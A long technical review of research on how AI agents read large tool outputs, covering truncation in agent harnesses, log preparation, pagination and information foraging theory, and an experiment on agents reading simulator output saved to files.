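Nesting can cause mistakes. One question in Kate and colleagues' dataset was where flight 1406 arrived. The flight was the first leg of a journey from Munich to Stockholm and landed in Helsinki. The model answered Stockholm, the arrival airport for the whole journey, which the JSON stores one level above the individual legs.

It is unclear whether deeper nesting causes more mistakes. Kate and colleagues found no clear relationship between Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy and how deeply the answer was nested. They also cut the API responses down to what was needed to answer the question, which raised accuracy by 8 to 38 points, depending on the model. But this shortened the average response from about 61,000 characters to 5,000, so the gain could come from less text, a simpler structure or fewer similar field names.

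Two benchmarks from 2026 differ on how much nesting depth affects models' performance with JSON. *Structure-BiEval* (2026) reports that performance dropped sharply beyond three levels of nesting, with Llama-3.1-70B scoring 0.93 on simple tasks and 0.69 on nested ones. The simple and nested tasks were also different in kind, so depth may not be the only cause. *ExtractBench* (2026), which asks models to turn documents into JSON, found that depth was a weak predictor of whether the output was valid. Models produced valid JSON for 90% of sports results, which had six levels, but for only 39% of research papers, which had five. The sports results repeated one pattern, while the fields in the research papers varied. *ExtractBench* tested writing JSON rather than reading it, but regularity may matter more than depth for reading too.

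*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) isolates depth, though in a different kind of task. Models had to work out the result of a chain of functions, each calling the next and adding a small number. Comment lines kept every prompt the same length. Accuracy was 88–100% with one function, at most 52% with four and at most 15% with eight. When eight of the models worked through the eight-function chain one step at a time, their accuracy rose to 43–99%.

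Finding a value inside nested JSON doesn't require a calculation at each level, so these figures don't carry over directly. The task is closer to following references between records, for example from an order to a customer and then to the customer's region. Neither Kate and colleagues nor the two benchmarks separate the effect of nesting depth on reading JSON from the effects of other sources of complexity in the response.

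When an agent reads a response in segments, a break between segments can split a record or separate it from the name of its list, as truncation can. In *TreeAgent*, Gu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested four agents built on small models that take notes as they read. On API responses of 8,000 to one million tokens, keeping records whole where possible raised the average score from 33.7% to 37.5%. Almost all of this gain came from one agent, which improved by 13 points, while the other three gained about one point or less. Labelling each segment with its place in the response added another half point.

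### JSON and more compact formats

JSON repeats every field name in every record, which uses many tokens. TOON, a more compact format, can write the field names once and list the values in rows, like a spreadsheet. TRON, another compact format, defines a template for records that share the same fields.

Kutschka and Geiger (2026), in *Notation Matters*, replaced JSON with these formats in the tool descriptions and tool results that open models received. TOON reduced total tokens by 2–18% and TRON by up to 27%, depending on the model. With TRON, accuracy changed by between +3 and −14 points. With TOON, Qwen3-32B matched its JSON score when it reasoned before answering but lost 8 points when it did not. Kutschka and Geiger always changed descriptions and results together, so the losses may not come from misread results.

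Format seems to matter little for stronger models. *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (2026) compared JSON, TOON, Markdown and YAML on tasks that involved writing database queries. Average accuracy across 11 models ranged from 72.3% to 75.4% depending on the format, and the differences were not statistically significant. The gap between a model's best and worst format was at most 5.4 points for the leading models, but 9.8 to 20.1 points for open ones.

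Format can also affect which records an agent receives. In Kutschka and Geiger's tests, tool results took up to 32% fewer tokens in TOON than in JSON. At that rate, about 47% more records would fit under the same token limit. Even if a model reads TOON slightly less accurately, it may do better overall when the target item would have been cut from the JSON version.

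## Truncated logs: an agent that diagnoses faults from kernel traces

An agent that reads a tool result can check only the records the harness delivers, whereas a program run on the complete result can check them all. Sehgal and colleagues measured how much one harness removed. Their agent diagnoses faults from kernel traces, which are logs of low-level events in the Linux operating system, such as a process starting or waiting for the processor. The researchers injected the faults themselves, so they knew which container (an isolated package in which a service runs) was responsible in each run.

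Over 720 runs, the agent's tools returned 11,189 results. The harness truncated 3,827 of them, about a third, and every cut left invalid JSON. It applied a fixed character limit to each result, regardless of how much room was left in the context window. The largest prompt in any run was 23,000 tokens, or 5.75% of the 400,000 available.

### A list that rarely arrived

Truncation removed some data much more often than other data. In 742 calls with truncated results, one list of containers reached the model 4.7% of the time, and the list next to it 99.3% of the time.

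The difference came from the order of the two lists. In its JSON output, the tool always put the list of what had started during the trace before the list of containers that were already running. The harness kept only the beginning of the output, so it cut the second list. The same happened with the online shop's listing, where `running` comes after `started`.

A trace from a real deployment of 21 containers shows the effect of truncation. A limit on processor time was slowing down one service, which had started before the trace began. The container listing was 33,370 characters long, but the harness allowed only 6,000.

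| List | Records produced | Records delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Early: started during the trace | 118 | 30 |
| Late: already running | 128 | 0 |

The slow service was in the late list. If 30 early records filled the 6,000-character limit, each took up about 200 characters. All 118 early records would then take up about 23,600, so the late list would begin at almost four times the limit. Even tripling the limit would have delivered only more early records. The whole listing would have fitted easily into the context window, filling about 8% of it even at one token per character.

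Sehgal and colleagues also applied both the prefix cut and a row-aware cut to 864 recorded results. The prefix cut broke every result that exceeded the limit, and the row-aware cut broke none. Most of the broken results came from tools that list things. The prefix cut broke 50% of process listings but only 1% of short summaries. Overall, it broke 2.5% of the 864 results, far below the 34% in the 720 runs, and the researchers do not explain the difference. Either way, a developer who inspects a few results at random could easily see only intact ones.

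The agent scored 40–55 out of 60 on faults that started a new process, which appear in the early list, but 0–24 out of 60 on faults in containers that were already running, which appear only in the late list. The researchers had previously attributed this gap to the limits of what kernel traces can show.

### Five places to lose information

The truncation affects the first step of the pipeline that Sehgal and colleagues use to describe a harness. Their agent divides an investigation among workers, which are subtasks with their own limits on tool use, and a final stage combines their findings into a diagnosis. Information can be lost at each step.

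| Step | What can go wrong | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Produced to delivered | The harness cuts a result | 34% of results cut |
| Delivered to acted on | A worker runs out of steps | 51% of 554 workers stopped exactly at the limit |
| Acted on to retained | The harness drops old messages, or resends too many | Keeping 150,000 characters of history instead of 80,000 raised token use from 303,000 to 545,000 |
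| Retained to transferred | A worker does not pass on its findings | 98 of the 554 workers passed on nothing |
| Transferred to stored | The next run starts without earlier findings | Not measured, because they kept runs separate on purpose |

The fourth step can mislead the agent much as truncation does. If a worker finds the cause but doesn't report it, the final stage may conclude that there was nothing to find. The figure for the third step comes from a single before-and-after comparison, so it is only an example.

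To track losses across these steps, the researchers propose measuring yield, the number of findings an agent records divided by the number of computations it runs. An agent that records 11 findings from 18 computations has a yield of 0.61. Yield does not measure whether the findings are relevant or correct.

### Testing the cut on its own

The field data cannot show that the truncation caused the wrong diagnoses, because Sehgal and colleagues also added two analysis tools when they repaired the harness, and any improvement might have come from those. They therefore experimented by putting individual defects back into the repaired harness while keeping the model, tools and tasks the same. They wrote down their predictions before each round of runs.

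The experiment used smaller traces, recorded from a coding agent working under resource limits, and scaled the character limit to match. A diagnosis counted as correct only if the agent named the culprit in its answer field. An earlier scoring program had accepted any mention of the culprit, and it gave one configuration 14 out of 15 instead of 2 before the researchers noticed the error.

The table gives the results for faults that started a new process. Each row covers three runs on each of five recordings, except the last, which covers ten runs in total. All figures except the correct answers are medians per run.

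| Configuration | Correct | Tool calls | Results cut | Computations | Yield | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired, with a row-aware cut | 14/15 | 53 | 0 | 18 | 0.61 | 567,000 |
| Prefix cut | 15/15 | 68 | 27 | 32 | 0.34 | +5% |
| Prefix cut, fields reversed | 15/15 | 76 | 30 | 36 | 0.31 | +14% |
| Fields reversed, no cut | 10/10 | 48 | 0 | 16 | 0.61 | −12% |

The prefix cut did not lower accuracy, but it increased tool calls by 28%, or by 43% when the fields were also reversed, and roughly doubled the number of computations. The agent recorded a median of 11 findings in all three configurations, so yield fell only because it needed more computations to reach them. Token use rose much less than the number of calls, probably because the truncated results were shorter.

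The last row shows that reversing the fields did no harm by itself. With the fields reversed, the prefix cut increased tool calls by 58%, from 48 in that row to 76.

A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss this drawback. Checking how full the context window was wouldn't reveal it either, since the median call used about 2.5% of the window. Sehgal and colleagues argue that running time also hides it, because agents spend a median of 84% of that time waiting for the model. This argument is less convincing, since extra rounds of tool calls add more waiting, and the researchers do not report how long the experiment's runs took.

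An unrelated improvement can also hide the problem. With a written procedure to follow, the agent reached the same diagnosis using 35% of the tokens. A team that saw this improvement might leave the truncation in place.

### The prediction that failed

The researchers predicted that reversing the fields would lower the agent's accuracy, because it moved the list containing the culprit from the part of the result that the harness kept to the part it deleted. The culprit disappeared from every listing the agent received, but the agent still named it in all 15 runs.

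The agent found the faulty process in a table it computed of processes sorted by activity. The process was the most active in the trace, with 14% of all kernel events, so it was in the first few rows, which a prefix cut keeps. The same kind of cut had removed it from another result because the rows were sorted differently.

Sehgal and colleagues concluded that truncation harms accuracy only when the agent has no other way to find the answer, and that it creates extra work before it causes errors. In the production trace, the agent had no other way to find the slow service. The service was one of five Java containers, each with about 1.4% of kernel events, so a table sorted by activity would not single it out.

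The researchers arrived at this rule after seeing the results, and the experiment supports only half of it. It shows that an agent can cope with truncation when it has another way to find the culprit, but the reported comparison includes no case where it had no other way.

*TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) gave five leading models records of failed agent runs and asked which step had introduced the fault. When the records left out the content of the agent's decisions, every model's accuracy fell to zero. Later evidence, such as the system's final state, was not enough to identify the step. Most of the tests used a single artificial type of fault, built so that the missing content was essential. They show that models cannot compensate for such a gap, but not how often real tool results have one.

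Models do not always flag insufficient evidence. When the records fitted more than one explanation, two of the five models still named a single step every time, under all of the benchmark's four prompts.

### Whether the cut caused the wrong answers

Sehgal and colleagues ran the agent repeatedly on the production trace to test a culprit that could be found by only one route. Three earlier attempts had been uninformative because even the repaired agent could not find the slow service. They then gave the workers more steps and added a way to request further pages, but the agent never needed it because every result fitted on the first page.

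The repaired agent named the right service in 3 of 6 runs. The agent was wrong in all 5 runs where the prefix was cut, and each of those runs included 10–14 broken results. This fits the rule, but 11 runs are too few to confirm it. If cutting the prefix made no difference and three of the 11 runs happened to succeed, all three would be in the repaired group about 12% of the time. All the runs also used the same trace, and the repaired agent's three failures were unrelated to missing data.

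The much larger gap in the field data has other possible explanations. For example, faults that start a new process may be easier to find than faults in a container that was already running, because the agent can notice the new process. The researchers call the link between the cut and accuracy in the field data a correlation. To test it properly, they plan to use a culprit that is hard to spot but reliably found by the repaired agent, and change only how the harness delivers the results.

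The evidence so far comes from one harness, one model and one kind of log. The loss of data is well established, because it follows from the length of the result and the order of its fields, but the number of wrong diagnoses it causes is still unknown.

### Seven agent frameworks

Of the seven agent frameworks whose code Sehgal and colleagues read, only langchain-core and smolagents have general-purpose truncation based on position. Three others do not shorten tool output at all, and one shortens only its own tracing data. Sehgal and colleagues also found a shell-command component that cuts output at line breaks and notifies the model when it does.

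The cut in langchain-core may matter less than the survey suggests. LangChain's reference page *get_buffer_string* describes a 500-character limit in a function that joins a conversation's messages into one string. The limit applies only to results from server tools, and only when the function writes XML. If this is the cut the survey found, it does not shorten an ordinary tool result on its way to the model. Smolagents would then be the only one of the seven with a general cut of that kind.

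### Build, test and incident logs

Developers more often use agents to read build and test logs than kernel traces. *LogDx-CI* (Oin, 2026) compared 11 ways of preparing such logs, using 35 real failures from GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically. The median log had about 5,000 lines. In one test, a model had to diagnose each failure in a single reply, while in another, an agent started with the same material but could also search the complete log for up to five turns.

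The table shows four of the methods. Both tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The score combines several measures of a good diagnosis, such as identifying the type of failure and the relevant files, with penalties for false claims.

| Starting material | Single reply | Agent | Agent's tool calls per log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines that match failure patterns, or the last 200 lines if there are too many matches | 0.730 | 0.735 | 1.00 |
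| Last 200 lines | 0.624 | 0.710 | 0.69 |
| Complete log | 0.368 | 0.688 | 1.68 |
| Heavily compressed log | 0.262 | 0.689 | 2.60 |

The choice of method made a large difference to single replies but little difference to the agent, which recovered missing evidence by searching. This took extra work, as in the kernel-trace experiment. An agent that started with the compressed log made 2.6 times as many tool calls as one that started with the matching lines. Oin warns that adding more cases could shift the average scores by 0.05, about the size of the differences between the agent scores in the table.

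When diagnosing in a single reply, the model scored worse with the complete log than with its last 200 lines, largely because it couldn't process the longest logs and gave no diagnosis for them. Removing the limit on a tool's output can therefore do more harm than crudely truncating it. Across the three models in the single-reply test, the compressed log led to confident but wrong diagnoses in 13% of cases, while the complete log led to none.

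Keeping only the end of the output works better for build logs than for tool output in general. *Squeez* (Kovács, 2026) measured how much of the needed evidence remained after different ways of shortening tool output. Its 618 test examples included source files, search results and logs. The last 10% of lines contained 5% of the evidence and the first 10% contained 14%, while a random 10% contained 10%. A small model trained to select lines for a specific question kept 86% of the evidence while removing 92% of the text. Kovács did not test whether agents complete more tasks with the shortened output.

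Agents that can't see why a test failed often run it again. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,200 runs of coding agents. Agents repeated a test without changing the code in between on 50–83% of tasks, depending on the agent and model. The researchers list three common causes: truncated or unclear output, not knowing how to run a project's tests, and getting stuck in a loop of reasoning. They do not report how many repeats each cause accounts for.

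In one example, an agent ran the same test eight times within nine steps. It filtered the output differently each time, but the filters kept removing the message that would have explained the error. Better truncation by the harness would not have helped, because the agent had shortened the output itself. It found the cause, an incompatibility with the installed version of Python, only after it set its own changes aside and ran the test again.

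Incident logs, which record failures in running services, can be too long to give a model in full. *Log-Insight* (2026) describes a system that reduces logs of up to three million lines to a summary of 7,000–20,000 characters. In four test runs, the system failed to find the cause. Two of those failures occurred because the summary left out information the model needed. In other failures, the summary included the true cause, but the model gave more weight to a more interesting explanation.

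Few studies of coding agents isolate the effect of the output limit. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, compared 176 combinations of model, benchmark and harness settings, but all of them cut tool results at 24,000 characters. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared limits of 100,000 and 30,000 bytes on 12 programming tasks. Its results were consistent with either a decrease or an increase in cost, and it could not establish from its records whether the lower limit had ever cut anything.

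## Pagination: whether coding agents ask for the next page

Pagination avoids the data loss that truncation causes, but only if the agent asks for the pages it needs. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) found no requests for a second page in the logs of a system in everyday use.

The logs came from middleware that connects coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor to seven online services, including project trackers and code hosts, and shortens any result that exceeds the agent's limit. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, results were too long for 37% of calls that listed epics (large units of planned work) and 28% of calls that fetched the changes in a merge request (a proposed edit to shared code). The agents could have requested the rest with a pagination cursor, but they always moved on to their next step instead.

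Petrova and colleagues do not report how many results were too long, or what notice the agents received about the missing part. Two other teams contributed statistics from their own Claude Code logs, but these covered the order of file searches, not pagination, so the count of zero comes from one system. That count includes only explicit requests for a second page, so it would leave out an agent that ran a more specific search instead.

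### Putting the right file first

If agents read only the first page, tool designers should choose carefully what goes on it. Petrova and colleagues compared several ways of sorting search results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks taken from real issues in 12 Python projects. For each task, they ran a text search for words from the issue, which returned up to 50 file paths. The target item was the file that a human programmer changed to resolve the issue.

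| Order of the list | Target first | Target in the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.6% | 38.4% |
| File-system order | 24.2% | 48.0% |
| Keywords plus four other signals | 30.2% | 49.4% |
| Keywords | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| Keywords, or file-system order if no keyword matches | 35.8% | 52.0% |

Search commands such as `grep` return files in file-system order, folder by folder. This order put the target first hardly more often than chance. Keyword order, which compares the words in each path with the words in the issue, moved the target into first place in 76 tasks and out of it in 22. Adding folder depth, file type, modification date and exact filename matches lowered the share of tasks with the target first by 4.8 percentage points, although the researchers had expected a further gain.

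In 44% of tasks, the list did not contain the target, so no order could have helped. One issue required a change to Django's `conf/global_settings.py`, a path that shares no words with the issue.

### Better ranking, same accuracy

The researchers then tested whether the better order helped a model find the file. For each of 100 tasks whose target was in the list, they gave five models the issue and the list and asked each to name the file most likely to contain the relevant code. Keyword order raised the share of these tasks with the target in first place from 50% to 70–72%.

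| Model | Accuracy, file-system order | Accuracy, keyword order | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.0% | 93.8% | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.8% | 93.0% | +2.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 93.3% | 90.5% | −2.8 |
| gemma4:26b | 86.3% | 87.3% | +1.0 |
| gpt-oss:20b | 81.8% | 82.5% | +0.7 |

None of the changes was statistically significant. Petrova and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends on whether the target is on the first page, not where on that page it appears. Li and colleagues also found that position had only small effects in recent models.

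But the prompt made this outcome likely. It gave the models seven rules for choosing a file. The first was to look for words from the issue in the path, which is the same comparison keyword ranking makes, and the last was to ignore the order of the list. A model that followed these rules would redo the ranking itself, whatever order the paths came in.

The test was also easy, because more than half of the lists had five paths or fewer. On the 36 lists with more than 20 paths, keyword order changed accuracy by between −2.1 and +3.4 points, but 36 tasks are too few to reveal a modest effect. The largest overall change, GLM-5.1's drop of 2.8 points, may have little to do with order, because that model received the version of keyword ranking that returns an empty list when no path matches the issue.

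The experiment barely tested the claim that being on the first page matters. Every target was in the list, and even the smallest page had room for at least ten paths. The models also answered in a single reply, so they could not request more. A stronger experiment would put the target on page two for some tasks and record whether the agent requested that page.

### Narrowing the search instead

Coding agents do respond to missing text, though often not by asking for the next page. *TurnCost* analyzed 600 runs of two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, with 56,164 tool results. Only 518 results (0.9%) contained a truncation notice, but 367 of the runs had at least one. Most results were short, with a median of 118 to 286 tokens depending on the agent and model.

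Of the 518 notices, 468 included advice on how to recover, such as narrowing the search with `grep -n`. Agents narrowed their query in the next step after 76.9% of these. The other 50 notices only marked that text was missing, and agents narrowed their query after 44.0% of them. No agent repeated the identical command, and only one run ended directly after a notice with advice.

The difference suggests that advice helps, but it does not come from an experiment, and the two kinds of notice may have appeared in different situations. The advice also told agents to narrow their search, so the higher figure partly measures how well they follow instructions. *TurnCost* does not establish whether the narrower query found the right text. It also excludes runs that reached the step limit, which could include agents that kept rereading a long log.

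Narrowing a query and asking for page two are different actions. *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (Huo, Parry and colleagues, 2026) calls the first *spawn*, which creates a new ranked list, and the second *select*, which reads the next item in an existing one. An agent that keeps reading the same list will eventually see everything in it. A narrower query can reach the target faster, but the agent has to know what to search for, and a wrong guess can exclude the target.

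In the online shop, for example, an agent might guess that a recent change caused the delay and limit the listing to services that started in the past hour. The new list would fit on one page, and `pay` would not be on it.

This distinction resolves most of the apparent conflict between the two sets of logs, and agents in both systems could have behaved the same way. Petrova and colleagues counted only requests with a cursor, so their count would be zero however many narrower queries the agents made. *TurnCost* sorted each next step into a narrower query, an identical command, the end of the run or anything else, with no separate category for requesting the next page.

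### Agents that do open the second page

In a controlled experiment, some agents asked for more results when the tool output indicated that more existed. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues asked agents to take an irreversible action on one record, such as cancelling "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", when two records matched. In one version, the search returned only one reservation, with the fields `total_matches: 2` and `has_more: true`, and the agent could get the other with one more call.

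The 36 earlier models in the study made that call in 855 of 2,880 runs, or 30%. Seven of them never did. The three newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, made it in all 240 of their runs.

The table shows how often agents went ahead with the action, which was always a mistake because the user had not said which record to use. The newest models each have their own column.

| What the search returned | Earlier models | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
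|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both records | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| One record, with the limit mentioned only in the tool's description | 84% | 38% | 81% | 68% |
| One record and no sign of another | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |

The wording and placement of the notice strongly affected the newest models' behavior. A count prevented every mistaken action, but a sentence in the tool's description often did not. With no notice, these models acted as if only one record existed, which was reasonable given the evidence they had.

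Most earlier models could state the correct count when asked, so failing to notice the field does not explain their behaviour. They went ahead in 8% of runs in which they opened the second record and 74% of runs in which they did not. The difference is partly because the agents chose whether to look, and a cautious model may be more likely both to look and to hold back.

Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to medium increased the share of runs in which it opened the second record from 8% to 79%, and high effort increased it to 95%. Instructing agents not to choose when several records fit cut mistaken actions by the earlier models from 54% to 9% when the search gave a count. But these models opened the second record in only 32% of runs, barely more than without the instruction, and mostly stopped without looking at it.

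Zhao and colleagues also surveyed the code of lookup tools. Among tools from MCP servers and agent toolkits, 40% of those that limited their results gave no sign that more records existed. In most of these cases, the underlying service had reported that there were more records, but the tool dropped that information.

The zero in Petrova and colleagues' logs may therefore reflect older models or unclear notices more than a fixed habit of agents. The two settings also differ, because the second record is obviously important when two reservations match and the action is irreversible, while an agent given a list of 50 file paths has to estimate whether another page is worth reading.

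### Information foraging theory

People face the same decision when they look through search results. *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments* (Pirolli and Card, 1995) explains it by adapting optimal foraging theory, which biologists use to study how animals get the most food for their time. A bird eating berries from a bush, for example, has to decide when so few are left that it should fly to another.

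In information foraging theory, a bush corresponds to a *patch*, a collection of information such as a database or a list of search results. For an agent, a saved file that it has not opened is also a patch. The forager tries to maximize its *rate of gain*,

$$
R=\frac{U}{T_s+T_h}
$$

where *U* is the value of the information gained, $T_s$ is the time spent searching for patches and $T_h$ is the time spent using them. The same formula works for an agent if tokens replace time.

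A forager cannot know what an unread page contains, so it relies on cues. The theory calls the perceived relevance or usefulness of these cues *information scent* (Qian and Liu, 2025, *Scent of Knowledge*). A `has_more` field gives only a weak scent, because it shows that another page exists but not what is on it. *Stratum* (2026) describes a memory system for coding agents that gives a stronger scent by including in its responses the number of pages and a hint such as "Page 2/3; create() is on this page."

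Pirolli and Card use the biologist Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem to determine when a forager should leave a patch. According to the theorem, a forager gets the highest long-term rate of gain by leaving each patch when the rate there falls to the average across all patches, including the time spent travelling between them. The forager should stay longer when travel takes more time, which lowers the average, and leave sooner when other patches are richer, which raises it. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) applies the theorem to simulated people who choose between staying on a page of search results and entering a new query.

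The theory also covers which patches to enter. A forager should skip any source that yields less per unit of time than the average of the better sources, however common the poor source is. In Pirolli and Card's example, junk mail that isn't worth reading doesn't become worth reading because more of it arrives. By the same reasoning, an agent has no reason to open a log just because it is long.

### When to stop reading a list

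For a list in pages, let *q* be the cost of a new query, *p* the cost of each page and $g_i$ the number of useful items on page *i*. After *n* pages, the rate of gain is

$$
R(n)=\frac{g_1+g_2+\dots+g_n}{q+np}
$$

and reading another page raises the rate only if $g_{n+1}/p$ is greater than $R(n)$. In other words, the next page has to yield more per token than the agent has averaged so far.

Suppose each page uses 4,000 tokens and every new query returns an equally good list. One tool sorts its results by relevance, so its three pages contain 4, 2 and 1 useful items. Another tool does not sort its results, and each page contains 2 useful items. The table shows useful items per 1,000 tokens, with the best stopping point in bold.

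| List | Cost of a new query | Stop after page 1 | Stop after page 2 | Stop after page 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted | 2,000 tokens | **4/6 = 0.67** | 6/10 = 0.60 | 7/14 = 0.50 |
| Sorted | 10,000 tokens | 4/14 = 0.29 | **6/18 = 0.33** | 7/22 = 0.32 |
| Unsorted | 2,000 tokens | 2/6 = 0.33 | 4/10 = 0.40 | **6/14 = 0.43** |
| Unsorted | 10,000 tokens | 2/14 = 0.14 | 4/18 = 0.22 | **6/22 = 0.27** |

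Page two of the sorted list yields 0.5 items per 1,000 tokens. When a query uses few tokens, the agent has already averaged 0.67 after page one, so it does better by starting a new query. When a query uses 10,000 tokens, the average after page one is 0.29, so it is worth reading page two but not page three.

Every page of the unsorted list also yields 0.5 items per 1,000 tokens. The average is always below 0.5 because it includes the tokens used by the query, so the agent should read to the end no matter how many tokens the query uses.

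Pirolli and Card found the same contrast in Scatter/Gather, a program that grouped documents into clusters and listed the titles in each cluster in no useful order. A user's gain rose at a constant rate as they read down the list. Pirolli and Card predicted that sorting the titles by relevance would increase the rate of gain and shorten the time a user should spend in each cluster.

Stopping after page one is often sensible for a web search, because the results are ranked and a poor first page suggests that later pages are worse. This is not the case for a file search in file-system order, where the first page is much weaker evidence about the next one.

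The same holds when a task needs only one file. Suppose, as in Petrova and colleagues' tasks, that the target has a 55.8% chance of being in the list and is equally likely to be on any of three pages. The chance of finding it on page one is 19%. If it isn't there, the chance for page two is 23%, and if it isn't there either, the chance for page three is 30%. Each page without the target makes it less likely that the list contains it, but the chance for the next page still rises because fewer pages remain.

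In the actual lists, the difference was small because most lists were short. If a page held ten paths, an agent that read only the first page would miss a target on a later page in 7.8% of tasks with file-system order and 3.8% with the best keyword order.

A narrower query can be better than either choice. If it used 2,000 tokens and returned five of the six unsorted items on one 4,000-token page, it would yield five items for 6,000 tokens. That is 0.83 items per 1,000 tokens, compared with 0.5 for the next page of the old list. The agents in *TurnCost* may have had good reason to narrow their searches, provided they knew a term that separated the useful items from the rest.

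Each page also adds to the cost of every later step, because the harness resends the conversation each time. *TurnCost* assumes that a model provider charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has already processed. At that price, a page of 4,000 tokens with 50 steps still to come costs as much as 24,000 new tokens. An unnecessary page therefore costs much more near the start of a run than near the end.

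### When a task needs every item

Maximizing the rate of gain is the wrong goal when a task requires every item. Suppose an agent has to rename a function, and the sorted list contains all seven places where the program calls it. Stopping after page one gives the best rate but leaves three calls using the old name, so the program fails. The last page yields only one item for 4,000 tokens, but the agent needs that item to complete the task. The aggregation questions in Kate and colleagues' dataset also require the complete set.

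West and Dragut (2026), in *PatchScout*, show how far rate and completeness can diverge. Their system uses language models to collect web pages on a theme, such as pages from every four-year university in the United States. Each search query opens a patch, made up of the results and the pages they link to. West and Dragut compared rules for when to leave a patch, with a limit of 10,000 page visits.

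| When the system leaves a patch | Visited pages that were relevant | Universities found |
|---|---|---|
| Its average gain falls below a moving average of earlier patches | 86.2% | 4.4% |
| The expected gain from its remaining links falls below the average of earlier patches | 77.7% | 20.3% |
| After 50 pages | 62.3% | 16.1% |

The rule with the highest share of relevant pages found far fewer universities than the other two in the table. Another rule based on past gain found only 2.4% of the universities. It spent 2,457 visits on a patch at the University of Chicago's website and collected 2,399 relevant pages there, but from only 28 web domains.

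Part of the problem was that the rules counted every relevant page as a gain, although the task called for different universities. If the rules had counted only new universities, the search would have moved on from Chicago much sooner. But it could still have abandoned a list that held the last few missing names, because such a list has a low yield.

In the search for the 197 accredited law schools, for example, two commercial research agents found 92% and 93% of the schools, while the best version of West and Dragut's system found 87%. One official directory lists almost all of them. West and Dragut's system reached that directory but ranked its roughly 200 links against all the other links it knew of. An agent that finds a complete list should read it to the end.

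Often no single list is complete, so reading one to the end is not enough. Huo and colleagues used a standard collection of search questions to test strategies for finding as many relevant documents as possible. Reading a single ranked list from the top was the least efficient strategy with all four search methods they tried. Writing several queries at the start and moving between their lists, returning to whichever had just produced a relevant document, gave the most complete results but required reading more documents.

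### Tests on language-model agents

Several researchers have built foraging theory into language-model systems, but this doesn't test whether agents already follow it. In West and Dragut's system, models estimate how promising each link is, but a fixed rule decides when to leave a patch. When the system switched patches at random instead, the share of law schools it found fell from 87% to 25%. No single rule was best for all four themes they tested.

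Qian and Liu used the theory to train a model. They rewarded correct answers and useful evidence found along the way, and reduced the reward for every step beyond the second. This reduction encourages the model to stop searching, but they evaluated the model mainly on the accuracy of its answers and did not compare its stopping points with the theorem's.

Other work studies foraging outside tool use. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) trained agents to collect apples in a simulated world. The agents, which were not language models, came close to the theorem's optimum but stayed in each patch too long. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) looks for signs of foraging in a language model's internal activity while the model lists concepts from memory.

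A direct test would give an agent the same items in sorted and unsorted lists and vary how much effort a new query takes. An agent that followed the theorem would read more pages when the list was unsorted or a new query took more effort. None of these studies does this. Zhao and colleagues come closest, because they varied what the search revealed about the next record, but not the effort of opening it.

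## Long reports saved to files: the PHREEQC experiment

An agent can leave a saved file unopened, just as it can fail to request a second page. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) used PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry, to measure how delivering output as a file affects agents' accuracy. PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers could re-run every simulation an agent had set up and recover its exact output.

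### One simulation, two output files

Each of the 158 questions describes a simulation and asks about one result, such as the pH at a certain step, with four answer options. In 137 of them the answer is a number, and the wrong options usually differ from the right one only in the last digit, so an estimate is not enough. The researchers began with 200 questions and dropped 42 that proved faulty when they re-ran them. Without the simulator, no model answered more than 46.2% correctly. A person with eight years' experience of PHREEQC got 60 out of 75 right.

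The agent had 24 steps to write an input file, run PHREEQC, read the output and write its answer. PHREEQC's report can be as long as 846,800 characters, and the researchers varied how the agent received it. In the *inline* version, the harness put the report directly into the tool result, keeping only the beginning and end if it was over 100,000 characters. In another version, the agent got a table of contents with the starting line of each section and could read any range of lines. In a third, it got no outline and had to search by keyword.

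An agent can also have PHREEQC write chosen quantities to a second file. This file holds the same results as the report, from the same run, but with more digits.

### How 2.751 became 2.750

One question asked for the pH of pure water after the addition of a little sulfuric acid. The options were 2.750, 2.751, 2.748 and 2.745. GPT-5.1, working with the table of contents, took four steps:

1. It wrote the input file and asked for a second output file containing the pH.
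2. It ran the simulation. The tool result named both output files and listed 19 entries from the report, including "Description of solution" at line 118.
3. It opened its own file, which gave the pH as 2.75065.
4. It answered 2.750.

The agent dropped the last two digits of 2.75065 instead of rounding it to 2.751. Line 120 of the report gives the pH as 2.751, which matches the correct option, but the agent never opened the report, even though it was only about 7,000 characters long. When the harness delivered the report inline, the same model answered correctly.

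### Computing, seeing and answering

To find out where accuracy was lost, Zhang and colleagues asked three things about each run with a numeric answer:

- **Compute:** did any of the agent's simulations produce the correct value?
- **See:** if so, did that value appear in a tool result the agent received?
- **Answer:** if so, did the agent choose the matching option?

The paper calls these stages build, exposure and closure. The researchers re-ran all 11,007 simulator calls to determine whether the agent had computed the value, and searched the tool results to determine whether the agent had seen it. Their automatic labels agreed with a manual reading in 52 of 58 runs. In the pH example, the agent computed the value and saw it, but did not answer with it.

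If *p*, *s* and *c* are the rates for the three stages, then

$$
\text{accuracy}=p\,s\,c+u
$$

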